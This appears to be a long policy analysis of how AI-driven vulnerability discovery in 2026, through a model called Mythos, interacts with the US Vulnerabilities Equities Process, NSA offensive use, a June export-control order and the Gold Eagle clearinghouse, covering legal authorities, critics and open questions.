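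An agency can also keep using a flaw after others find it. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites an average of 243 days for organisations to patch. A target that patches slowly stays vulnerable for months after the vendor ships a fix, although the well-defended targets that agencies most need zero-days to attack tend to patch sooner.

Healey lists systems that AI-driven defence may not reach, including industrial controls, hospital equipment, satellites, weapons and home routers. Flaws in these could keep their value for years. Some are what Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", because the vendor no longer maintains the product and will never patch it. Disclosing such a flaw also achieves less. So the argument that keeping flaws secret has lost its value is stronger for current, widely searched software than for old equipment.

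More rediscovery does not always make keeping a flaw secret more harmful. If Microsoft finds the flaw with its own AI tools and patches it, the agency loses access and nobody suffers an attack. In the inequality, r has risen but a has fallen. The dangerous case is a product that criminals can afford to search and its maker cannot. A volunteer project with a long queue of reports is close to that case, because a flaw may stay unpatched after an honest finder reports it, while someone else finds it too.

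### Replacing what an agency discloses

A second argument for disclosure is that AI makes flaws easy to replace. V includes only intelligence that the agency could not get another way, so if the agency can find a substitute within days, it loses little by giving up the original. Provos's audits cost at most a few hundred dollars, and Mythos built working exploits overnight, whereas BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit.

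This works only if plenty of suitable flaws remain. A crash in a video library cannot replace a way into a particular phone, and an agency may have to test a new exploit against many versions before relying on it. The replacement also comes from code that everyone else is searching, so it may not last any longer than the flaw it replaced.

Ablon and Bogart pointed out that if a program contains so many flaws that an agency can always replace one it discloses, the disclosure gives users only modest protection, because an attacker can find another flaw too. If Mozilla is right that defenders will eventually exhaust the supply, disclosures will protect users more over time, but the agency will have to spend more to replace each flaw.

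Cheaper discovery could also persuade an agency to keep more flaws, since nothing obliges it to hold the number steady and disclose the surplus. If its stock grew from 50 to 500, even a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would mean other people found about 28 of them annually instead of three, and a thief who broke into the store could take ten times as many. An agency loses less by disclosing a flaw it can replace cheaply, but somebody still has to make it disclose.

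### Using old flaws before they expire

Someone who holds a zero-day and expects it to stop working soon has a reason to use it now. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written after the Mythos announcement, raised the possibility that spies and criminals would rush to use their zero-days before AI-assisted defenders patched them. If a flaw has a 94% chance of surviving another year, saving it for a later target makes sense if that target is worth at least about 6% more than today's. If the chance is 50%, the later target has to be worth at least twice as much.

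The post's author, who says they lack a substantial security background, also gives reasons to doubt the prediction. The most valuable flaws may be ones that Mythos cannot find. The right target may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that it still makes sense to wait. Owners who expect to have powerful search tools of their own may value their current stock less and feel no hurry to use it. Owners may also have seen the change coming and adjusted before April. Defenders are more likely to notice a flaw that is widely used, so a careful spy agency has more to lose from a rush than a criminal gang that wants a few weeks of ransom payments.

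The rise in zero-day attacks that Google counted in 2026 could partly come from owners using up flaws they already held, but it is too small to suggest a general rush to use them. Newly found flaws or better detection could also explain the rise.

A government also loses less by disclosing a flaw that will soon stop being useful. One of Daniel's 2014 questions was whether an agency could use a flaw for a short time and then disclose it, and that option is more attractive when flaws have shorter lives. The US charter's yearly review is poorly suited to such flaws, because if the yearly risk of rediscovery is 50%, someone else will find about half of them before their first review.

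## Government offensive interests and the AI developers, April to December 2026

An intelligence agency whose zero-days stop working sooner needs a steadier supply of new ones. By April 2026, AI developers had a cheap way to find them, and American agencies soon had access to it. Some of what followed is on the record, but the claims about offensive use come from a few unnamed people.

### How the agencies came to use Mythos

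Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities, according to an unnamed company official in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. A second unnamed source, familiar with the thinking of several intelligence agencies, said the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find flaws in networks. The article also quotes Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, who predicted "a real equity conversation" because a flaw that an agency exploits in an adversary's network may also exist in American infrastructure.

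Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House told all federal agencies to stop using its products. According to Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*, the Pentagon had six months to phase the products out, and a California judge had blocked the ban for other agencies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it presumably relied on the six-month phase-out period.

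Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, as Resilient Cyber noted. Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed officials, that the agency was searching Microsoft software for flaws and comparing Mythos with its other tools. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, says the officials did not disclose what Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about it. Microsoft also had access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner. If the NSA reported everything it found, Microsoft gained a second team searching its software, but if the agency kept some flaws secret, it was relying on Microsoft to miss them while using the same model.

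The most serious claim came in early June, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on the Financial Times report.

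If the report is right, it does not contradict Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, because hacking a foreign network is neither domestic surveillance nor the use of a fully autonomous weapon.

Officials were more open about defensive tests. In late June, The Express Tribune (2026), in an article about an AP report, included a remark attributed to the NSA's chief that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official said this happened during a red-team test, in which the government attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026).

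By August, the NSA's deputy director had said publicly that the agency sought access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies had joined the government's testing programme (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO operators build and run AI agents in an exercise (Tucker 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

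### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company disabled the models for everyone late that night.

The order followed a scramble of about a day. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The letter, obtained by Reuters, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).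 Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

White House limits on Mythos 5 also affected the government's own hackers, and by 24 June parts of the NSA had lost access to the model (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as one of several reversals in the administration's policy on powerful models.

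Anthropic made promises in return. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant. DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and address them. The wording could cover talks about how Anthropic handles the flaws it finds, though nothing public shows that such talks were included.

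The order's legal basis was weak. The most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before sent one that covered every foreigner.

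According to Rasser, it is unclear whether a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

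A similar order requiring a licence for vulnerability reports could prevent a developer from privately warning many open-source maintainers, because they are foreigners. It would be much weaker against publication, since export controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can read. The developer might then find it legally easier to publish a flaw than to report it privately to the maintainer who could fix it.

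The order still put pressure on Anthropic, whether or not a court would have upheld it. The company lost worldwide sales of its best models for 18 days and made commitments to get them back. In August a group of senators asked the administration for a clear public framework, in a letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026).

### Access to models before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release and expressly rules out a licensing requirement. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced S.5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which would make this pre-release access compulsory.

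| | Executive Order 14409 | S.5061 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers give access? | No | Yes |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | At least 21 days before the model goes on the market |
| Who receives it | The federal government | The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center |
| What they receive | Access to the model | The model's weights and the software needed to run it |
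| Which models count | The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials | Those that could pose serious risks, judged with tests from a new board |
| Can the government block release? | No | No |
| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day |
| Limits on how the government uses the model | "Appropriate" terms, which the order leaves open | None stated |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who holds them can run it without the developer. Under S.5061, the NSA could run the model on its own computers to search for flaws, and the developer would not see the questions or the answers. The bill sets no date for deleting the weights.

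King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that, under the bill, the developer would not need approval to release the model and could ignore the NSA's security advice. The law firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ended.

The executive order makes access subject to confidentiality, "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so a developer could ask for a term limiting the government to defensive testing. Whether any developer has done so is unknown. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework on time but did not disclose its contents or name the reviewers.

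Early access gives an agency a head start over defenders as well as attackers. Suppose the NSA receives a model 30 days before the trusted partners and finds a flaw in a widely used router on day 5. If it reports the flaw at once, the manufacturer may have a patch ready before anyone else has the model. If it wants to keep the flaw and another agency objects, the VEP's 13 business days of preliminary stages would end on about day 23. The board normally meets monthly, so it might not decide until after day 50. By then the partners would have had the model for three weeks and might have found the flaw themselves.

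The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that the White House first planned a 90-day window but cut it because officials worried about competition with China. That would have left time for a board decision and a repair, but also given an agency two more months to exploit the flaws it found.

The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and the agency's staff help test them. The NSA also serves as the VEP's secretariat and gathers intelligence from foreign networks. Separate parts of the agency may do this work, but neither the order nor S.5061 requires a barrier between testers and hackers.

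The bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 90 days how many flaws AI systems are finding, how this affects the VEP, and whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the case for disclosure. A separate clause would require the VEP agencies to review how they handle "artificial intelligence security vulnerabilities". The bill defines these as weaknesses in AI systems, such as a way to steal a model, so the clause would not cover a router flaw found by an AI model.

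### Five ways an agency could benefit

An agency can gain from a developer's ability to find flaws in at least five ways, and the rules differ for each.

| What the agency does | Main rule | Would the VEP apply? | Public case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with the developer's model | The agency's legal powers and its contract with the developer | Yes, unless a partner agreement excludes the flaw | NSA searches of Microsoft software, according to unnamed officials |
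| Sees the developer's findings early | The developer's disclosure policy | Probably not, if the developer plans rapid disclosure | OpenAI and others told US and foreign officials about the PHP flaws, with no sign of offensive use |
| Asks the developer to delay a report | No specific rule | It covers the agency's decision about the flaw, but does not bind the developer | None |
| Pays for findings | Procurement law and the contract | Yes on paper, but confidentiality terms may exclude the flaw | None involving an AI developer |
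| Compels the developer to hand over findings | No statute clearly allows it | Probably, because the government would learn of the flaw | None |

The VEP fits best when an agency uses the model to search for flaws, because the agency itself makes the discovery. The developer may know nothing about it. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic told a court it had no visibility into its models after deployment and no "kill switch" for them. Engineers working inside the agency might see more, but they could not report a classified finding to the vendor. A confidentiality clause meant to protect the developer's trade secrets could also weaken the VEP if officials treated the contract as one of the partner agreements that can restrict review.

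Under the charter's exemption for researchers' reports, no board reviews whether an agency may use a reported flaw before the patch ships. In the PHP case, the patch took about two months. An agency that saw the finding early and had a target running PHP could have gained a good deal in that time, and OpenAI's policy would not have forbidden it.

**Asking a developer to delay a report** would be the hardest approach to detect from outside. On 2 November Anthropic had more than 4,000 confirmed findings it had not reported, so one more would not stand out. Its public ledger gives the date of each finding, so an outsider could eventually see that a report had taken eight months, but not why. Neither company's disclosure policy would rule out the delay.

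A request to delay also has drawbacks for the agency. The company's staff learn which flaw the agency cares about, and the agency may gain little time if someone else finds the flaw. An agency would have most reason to ask if it needed only a few more weeks for an operation already under way.

**Paying for findings.** Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not rule out selling findings to the government. A developer could also sell only the use of a tool, and the FBI kept a purchase of that kind out of the VEP in the San Bernardino case. Congress requires intelligence agencies to report on the flaws they buy only through 2026, so the requirement will end just as AI developers become able to supply such flaws in bulk.

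Under S.5061, an agency would rarely need to compel a developer to hand over its findings, because it could take the model and repeat the search. The agency would still lack the developer's records of which findings were real.

### What the government can force a developer to do

Besides export controls, the government can use its buying power. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract in the dispute over surveillance and weapons, and that the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The contract was worth less than 2% of the $10.9 billion in revenue Anthropic was then projecting for a single quarter. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, because it could also cost Anthropic the business of every company that sells to the Pentagon.

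On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had used the label to retaliate unlawfully against Anthropic for insisting on safety limits, which the First Amendment protected. Faegre Drinker reports that she suspended the ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal, and that a related case was still pending in Washington. The government can decline to buy from a company that will not delay reporting a flaw, but if the judge's reasoning survives appeal, it would have more trouble punishing that company for refusing in public. Quiet pressure would be harder to prove in court, since officials could give another reason for a lost contract.

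The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Whether it covers access to AI models or control over the flaws they find is largely untested. An order for access to a model might qualify, but an order to keep quiet about a flaw looks much less like a purchase of goods or services. In June a compliance website, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), mentioned a "DPA use question" awaiting an answer from Congress, but there is no public evidence that the government has used the Act to obtain a developer's findings.

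A developer's employee who learns about a flaw through classified work must keep it secret under a secrecy agreement, even if the developer's published policy would call for a report. If the developer's public research team finds the same flaw, it should be free to report it, but the agency may suspect a leak. The hashes that Anthropic publishes would help, because a hash dated before its staff learned of the agency's flaw would show that the company had found it independently.

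Free-speech law protects a developer most when it wants to publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government still faces a heavy burden when it asks a court to block publication in advance. A written description of a flaw should be easier to defend than a working exploit, which a judge might treat more like a tool. If the developer agrees to stay silent, the First Amendment doesn't help the people running the software, because it gives them no right to be told about the flaw.

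The government therefore has the most leverage over a developer that wants something from it, such as a contract or permission to sell a model abroad.

### Discloser, supplier and regulated company

For most of 2026, Anthropic has reported flaws to hundreds of open-source projects while supplying the NSA, where it reportedly helps with offensive work. Its ability to sell its best models has also depended on the Commerce Department. OpenAI runs its own disclosure programme while supplying the Pentagon and NATO, and Executive Order 14409 invites it to submit models to the NSA for testing.

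These roles can conflict over a single flaw. Suppose Mythos finds a way into a popular email server. Anthropic's policy is to report the flaw to the server's maker, but a government customer wants the report delayed so that it can read a foreign ministry's email for another month. The officials asking for the delay work for the same administration that will decide whether Anthropic's next model needs an export licence, and the company would see that connection even if nobody made a threat.

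ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a discussion with two former US officials, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector equities process. One of the officials, Ben Buchanan, advises Anthropic. The comparison partly fits, because Anthropic decides who learns about serious flaws and when. But an equities process weighs defence against offence, and Anthropic presented Glasswing as purely defensive. If Anthropic weighs the two at all, no outsider observes the decision, and nobody publishes even a limited count like the one the VEP produces.

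The conflict could damage disclosure even if Anthropic never delays a report. Glasswing expanded in June to partners in more than 15 countries. A foreign manufacturer that uses Mythos to scan its private code has to trust that the results will not reach the NSA, where Anthropic engineers reportedly work. If it doubts that, it may use a weaker model or leave the code unsearched. Its customers would then run software with flaws that Mythos could have found.

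### The arguments over offensive access

Supporters of offensive access argue that hostile states will use similar models whatever the United States does. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives this as the reported reason for the NSA's work. Transformer argued in April that the Pentagon should want Mythos to secure infrastructure and to use against adversaries, and that relying on OpenAI alone was risky while America's lead lasted. Spying on a hostile military can also reveal an attack before it happens, and an agency without the best tools will keep hacking with worse ones.

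Access to commercial models could also improve agencies' decisions about which flaws to keep. An agency can run a model on software in which it holds zero-days and see which ones the model finds. It should disclose those first, because outsiders are most likely to find them soon. If the model misses a flaw, that is weaker evidence that outsiders will miss it too, but it is still more useful than a rediscovery rate from 2017.

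Some supporters would add that an elected government, not a company, should decide whom the country spies on. That is a good reason for a developer not to choose targets. But it doesn't oblige the developer to help, just as a locksmith isn't obliged to work for the police, particularly when other companies are willing to do the work.

Opponents can point out that the United States and its targets use the same software. The NSA reportedly tested Mythos on Microsoft products, which run in American hospitals as well as foreign ministries. Cheap searches could also add flaws to an agency's stock faster than a board that meets monthly can review them. Both the NSA and Anthropic have also had security failures. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, and at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, as Just Security reported.

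The strength of these objections depends on what the agency gets from the developer. If the agency only uses the model to search for flaws, the developer and the vendor can still find the same flaws and fix them, which limits how long the agency can exploit them. Buying a finding or delaying a report removes that limit, because the people best placed to get the flaw fixed have agreed not to. Unnamed officials say the NSA has used Mythos to search for flaws. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has delayed or sold a finding for any government, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a count of such requests, so outsiders cannot check.

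## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 invites AI developers to show the government their models before release. It also gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for the flaws those models find. The clearinghouse, which the administration named Gold Eagle, is meant to receive vulnerability reports from many finders, remove duplicates, rank the rest and pass them on for repair. If it works as planned, the government will regularly receive zero-days found by others, while keeping some zero-days for its own use.

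The clause of the White House order that establishes the clearinghouse gives it three jobs. It coordinates scanning so that companies do not all search the same code, discovers and validates flaws, and coordinates and prioritizes repairs while helping to distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, and the clause does not authorize the clearinghouse to order anyone to report or fix a flaw.

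The Treasury leads the clearinghouse. The order directed the Treasury secretary to consult the National Cyber Director (a White House post), CISA, and the director of the NSA, who was to act for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

### The July launch

The deadline was 2 July. A CyberScoop commentary published the following week warned that haste might produce something that "functions like a committee", collecting information and then stalling at the hard part. On 14 July the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. The statement credits the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, along with unnamed open-source partners and infrastructure companies, but doesn't mention the NSA.

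The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. A month later, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

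The membership is also unclear. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic said it would take part, but the administration named no participating companies. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. The government would therefore find zero-days through the clearinghouse as well as receive them.

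### From report to patch

Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that CERT/CC built to replace coordination by email and has used since 2020. A finder can submit a report, in some cases anonymously, and then discuss it there with the vendor and the coordinator. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the new part as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and forwards selected ones to VINCE. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) gives a similar summary of CISA's August fact sheet, in which Gold Eagle does the first sorting and a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE. Ordinary reports are still meant to go directly to VINCE.

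Suppose a regional bank's AI tool finds a flaw in an open-source file-transfer library and the bank reports it to Gold Eagle.

| Step | What officials have described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The platform accepts AI-generated reports in bulk | Which confidentiality terms cover the bank's report |
| Removing duplicates | Software matches the report against others | Whether the bank learns that someone else found the flaw first |
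| Validation | Software, then government and industry engineers, check that the flaw is real | Which companies supply the engineers, and what they may take back to their employers |
| Ranking | The same engineers decide what to fix first | Which criteria they use, and whose exposure counts most |
| Notice to the maker | A qualifying report opens a VINCE case, and CERT/CC coordinates disclosure | What happens to a report that does not qualify |
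| Notice to operators | In July, officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks | Who gets the warning, and how long before the public |

Official accounts differ slightly on the middle steps. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would use AI to analyse and rank incoming reports. The choice of system affects whether a government platform or a university one holds the most complete list of unpatched flaws.

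Removing duplicates is probably the most useful of these jobs, because kernel and Samba maintainers often receive reports of the same flaw from several people. It also requires the clearinghouse to keep the details of every open report, so that it can compare new reports with them. Keeping only hashes, like those Anthropic publishes, would not work, because two people would describe the same flaw in different words, which would produce different hashes.

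The value of coordinating the scans themselves is less certain. Two companies searching the same library may be wasting money, but Aikido's test showed that a second search often finds flaws the first missed. A clearinghouse that directed the second company to a different library would save computing time but might leave flaws undiscovered.

### What the NSA may do with a report

The order puts no limit on what the NSA or the military may do with a flaw that arrives through Gold Eagle. The next section, on access to unreleased models, provides for "use, and nondisclosure requirements", but the clearinghouse clause has no equivalent. The order's closing provisions say that it does not affect the authority agencies already have by law, so it can hardly be read as a new restriction on the NSA. The launch statement does not address such limits, and K&L Gates found no guidance on confidentiality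 by 29 July. Rules might exist in classified guidance or in agreements with participants.

The nearest thing to a published limit is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share threat information with the government, and allows federal agencies to use that information only for listed purposes, including protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and dealing with certain serious crimes and dangers to life. The list does not include reading a foreign ministry's email, although an agency might argue that breaking into a foreign hacking team's servers protects American systems.

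That limit applies only to information shared under the 2015 law, so it would not cover a flaw that the government found with its own scan. K&L Gates also warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university-run platform qualifies.

Reports could reach the military in at least two ways, because the Department of War helps run Gold Eagle and also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. K&L Gates explains that research centres of this type must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which makes them reasonable custodians of companies' secrets, but they must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. CERT/CC's policy already allows it to tell sponsors about a flaw before publication. Nobody has produced evidence that an agency has used a Gold Eagle report for an attack, but there is no published promise that agencies won't. Companies can choose not to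 report to Gold Eagle, unlike manufacturers subject to China's two-day rule, who must report.

Whether a report triggers the VEP depends on how the government learned of the flaw. The charter's exemption for flaws meant for rapid disclosure would probably cover the bank's report, but the charter does not define "rapid". If the report waits six weeks for an analyst and CERT/CC then allows its usual 45 days, officials will know about the flaw 87 days before the public does, and the board will not have reviewed it.

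When Gold Eagle itself discovers a flaw by running Mythos, the government has found it, so the charter's presumption in favour of disclosure plainly applies. On a plain reading, the charter's review process applies too. Even an undisputed flaw could then take six business days to clear the notice and reply stages, and every agency on the board would see it. At a few hundred flaws a week, officials would be tempted to treat Gold Eagle's own engineers as "security researchers" and use the exemption. That would get patches out sooner but remove the only formal review. No public document shows which reading officials have adopted.

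The hardest case is a report of a flaw that the NSA already holds. The charter's one-day review applies only when others are exploiting a retained flaw, not when someone has merely found it. An agency that wanted to keep using the flaw could ask for a low ranking without having to stop the report, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that ranking from an honest judgement that other flaws were more urgent. Access to the reports could also encourage disclosure, because the NSA would see which of its flaws others had found and have a reason to disclose other flaws in the same group early.

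There is no published limit on how long Gold Eagle may hold findings. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists this among the open questions, along with whether a software company in the programme may warn its own customers. CERT/CC's 45-day rule presumably applies once a case opens in VINCE, but there is no known deadline for Gold Eagle to pass on a report it has received.

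### Critics and the government's replies

Katie Moussouris, who now runs the security consultancy Luta Security, has been the most detailed critic. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could sit in VINCE for weeks or months. Checking 10,000 reports would take a year at the pace of the outside firms that check Anthropic's findings.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated" because people using Mythos and similar models had become much better at discarding false findings. A high share of Anthropic's checked findings proved real, which partly supports his view, but someone still has to grade and fix the flaws.

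Moussouris also doubts that one body can rank flaws for everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that CISA's own instructions to federal agencies use four criteria for ordering patches, and that two or three of them depend on the organisation applying them. A hospital, a bank and a ministry may all run the same faulty library and have good reasons to patch it at different speeds. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that acting CISA director Nick Andersen called in August for "ruthless prioritization". The two positions are compatible if Gold Eagle supplies facts about a flaw and lets each operator decide what to patch first. Lorenc thinks government has an important role in telling people what action they can take.

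There was a practical case for having the Treasury lead Gold Eagle, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris objected that researchers and maintainers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury had neither those relationships nor the mission. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had given the coordinating role to CISA, so the government should restaff that agency instead of recreating its work elsewhere. CISA responded publicly that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse will reduce risk to essential software. It did not explain why the Treasury should be in charge.

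Banks have another reason to be cautious. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems may be disclosing it to its regulator's parent department.

Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot", since a thief could steal from one database instead of a thousand projects. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the clearinghouse but makes the same point, and recommends strict access controls and continuous monitoring from the start. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue is the obvious precedent. Moussouris also notes that CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud sat in a public code repository for six months. Officials said at the launch that they were designing the distribution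 system to prevent leaks, but gave no details.

A thief would gain much less from a store that held flaws for only a few days. The danger therefore depends heavily on the capacity problem, because every week of backlog adds to what a thief could take.

Mayer Brown asked which infrastructure operators would see the findings and whether every flaw would go to them in the same way. In the example of the file-transfer library, a large bank inside the programme might block the vulnerable service two weeks before the public heard of the flaw, while a credit union outside stayed exposed. Some early notice is sensible, since a hosting company can protect thousands of customers at once. But the membership and criteria are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a firm received a warning because it protects many people or because it has good contacts at the Treasury. Former CISA official Bob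 Costello, however, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing could help towns and small operators that can't find flaws themselves, though they would need to be on the list to benefit.

Some critics would prefer to have no government clearinghouse. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that one invites regulatory capture and gives the state more visibility into companies' proprietary technology. It argues for decentralised disclosure instead and cites Project Glasswing as a success. Glasswing found flaws quickly, but Anthropic's backlog of reports of unpatched flaws makes it a poor example of getting open-source code repaired.

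Industry had also built several coordination schemes by July, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, run by IBM and Red Hat. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, saw no clear need to create another body instead of giving existing ones more money. CISA replied that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. That fairly answers the charge of a takeover, but a volunteer maintainer could now hear about the same flaw through four programmes. Gold Eagle can remove duplicates only from the reports it receives, and Lorenc expects most finders to go to the maintainer first.

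### Results and standing in December 2026

Neither the launch statement nor the public accounts of CISA's August guidance give the number of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches shipped. In mid-August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates, time to patch and how often bugs recur before the clearinghouse began to affect them, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped". Without such a baseline, outsiders can establish only that an intake system exists. Anthropic's dashboard, though flawed, does show the shortage of patches.

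The official description also became narrower. In July the White House described Gold Eagle as a national system to find flaws, rank them and get them patched "at a speed and scale never seen before". In its August fact sheet, CISA called it "a software capability" for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. The narrower version is more believable and would still help maintainers, but it leaves writing and installing patches, for which labor is scarce, to the people already doing it.

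### The 2015 law and the 11 December deadline

Gold Eagle needs companies to volunteer information that could be used against them. If the regional bank reports a flaw in its own payment software and criminals exploit it a month later, customers who sue will want to know when the bank learned of the flaw. The report would show that the bank knew before the attack. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a similar warning from a cybersecurity lawyer that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

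The 2015 law is supposed to remove that fear. If a company meets the law's conditions, it can't be sued for sharing the information, and it is protected from antitrust claims and from losing legal privilege. The law also exempts the information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. A senior White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

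The protection has gaps beyond the doubt over reports sent through a university platform. It does little for independent researchers, who rely mainly on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions. FDD's policy brief recommends that Congress create new legal protection specifically for AI-found flaws. A clearinghouse is most useful for flaws that have no fix yet, but Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies would be most hesitant to report those.

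The law has also been close to expiry for more than a year. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten years. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the short extensions that followed, with further brief lapses between some of them. The administration asked for another ten years. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House instead approved a spending measure in September that moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December.

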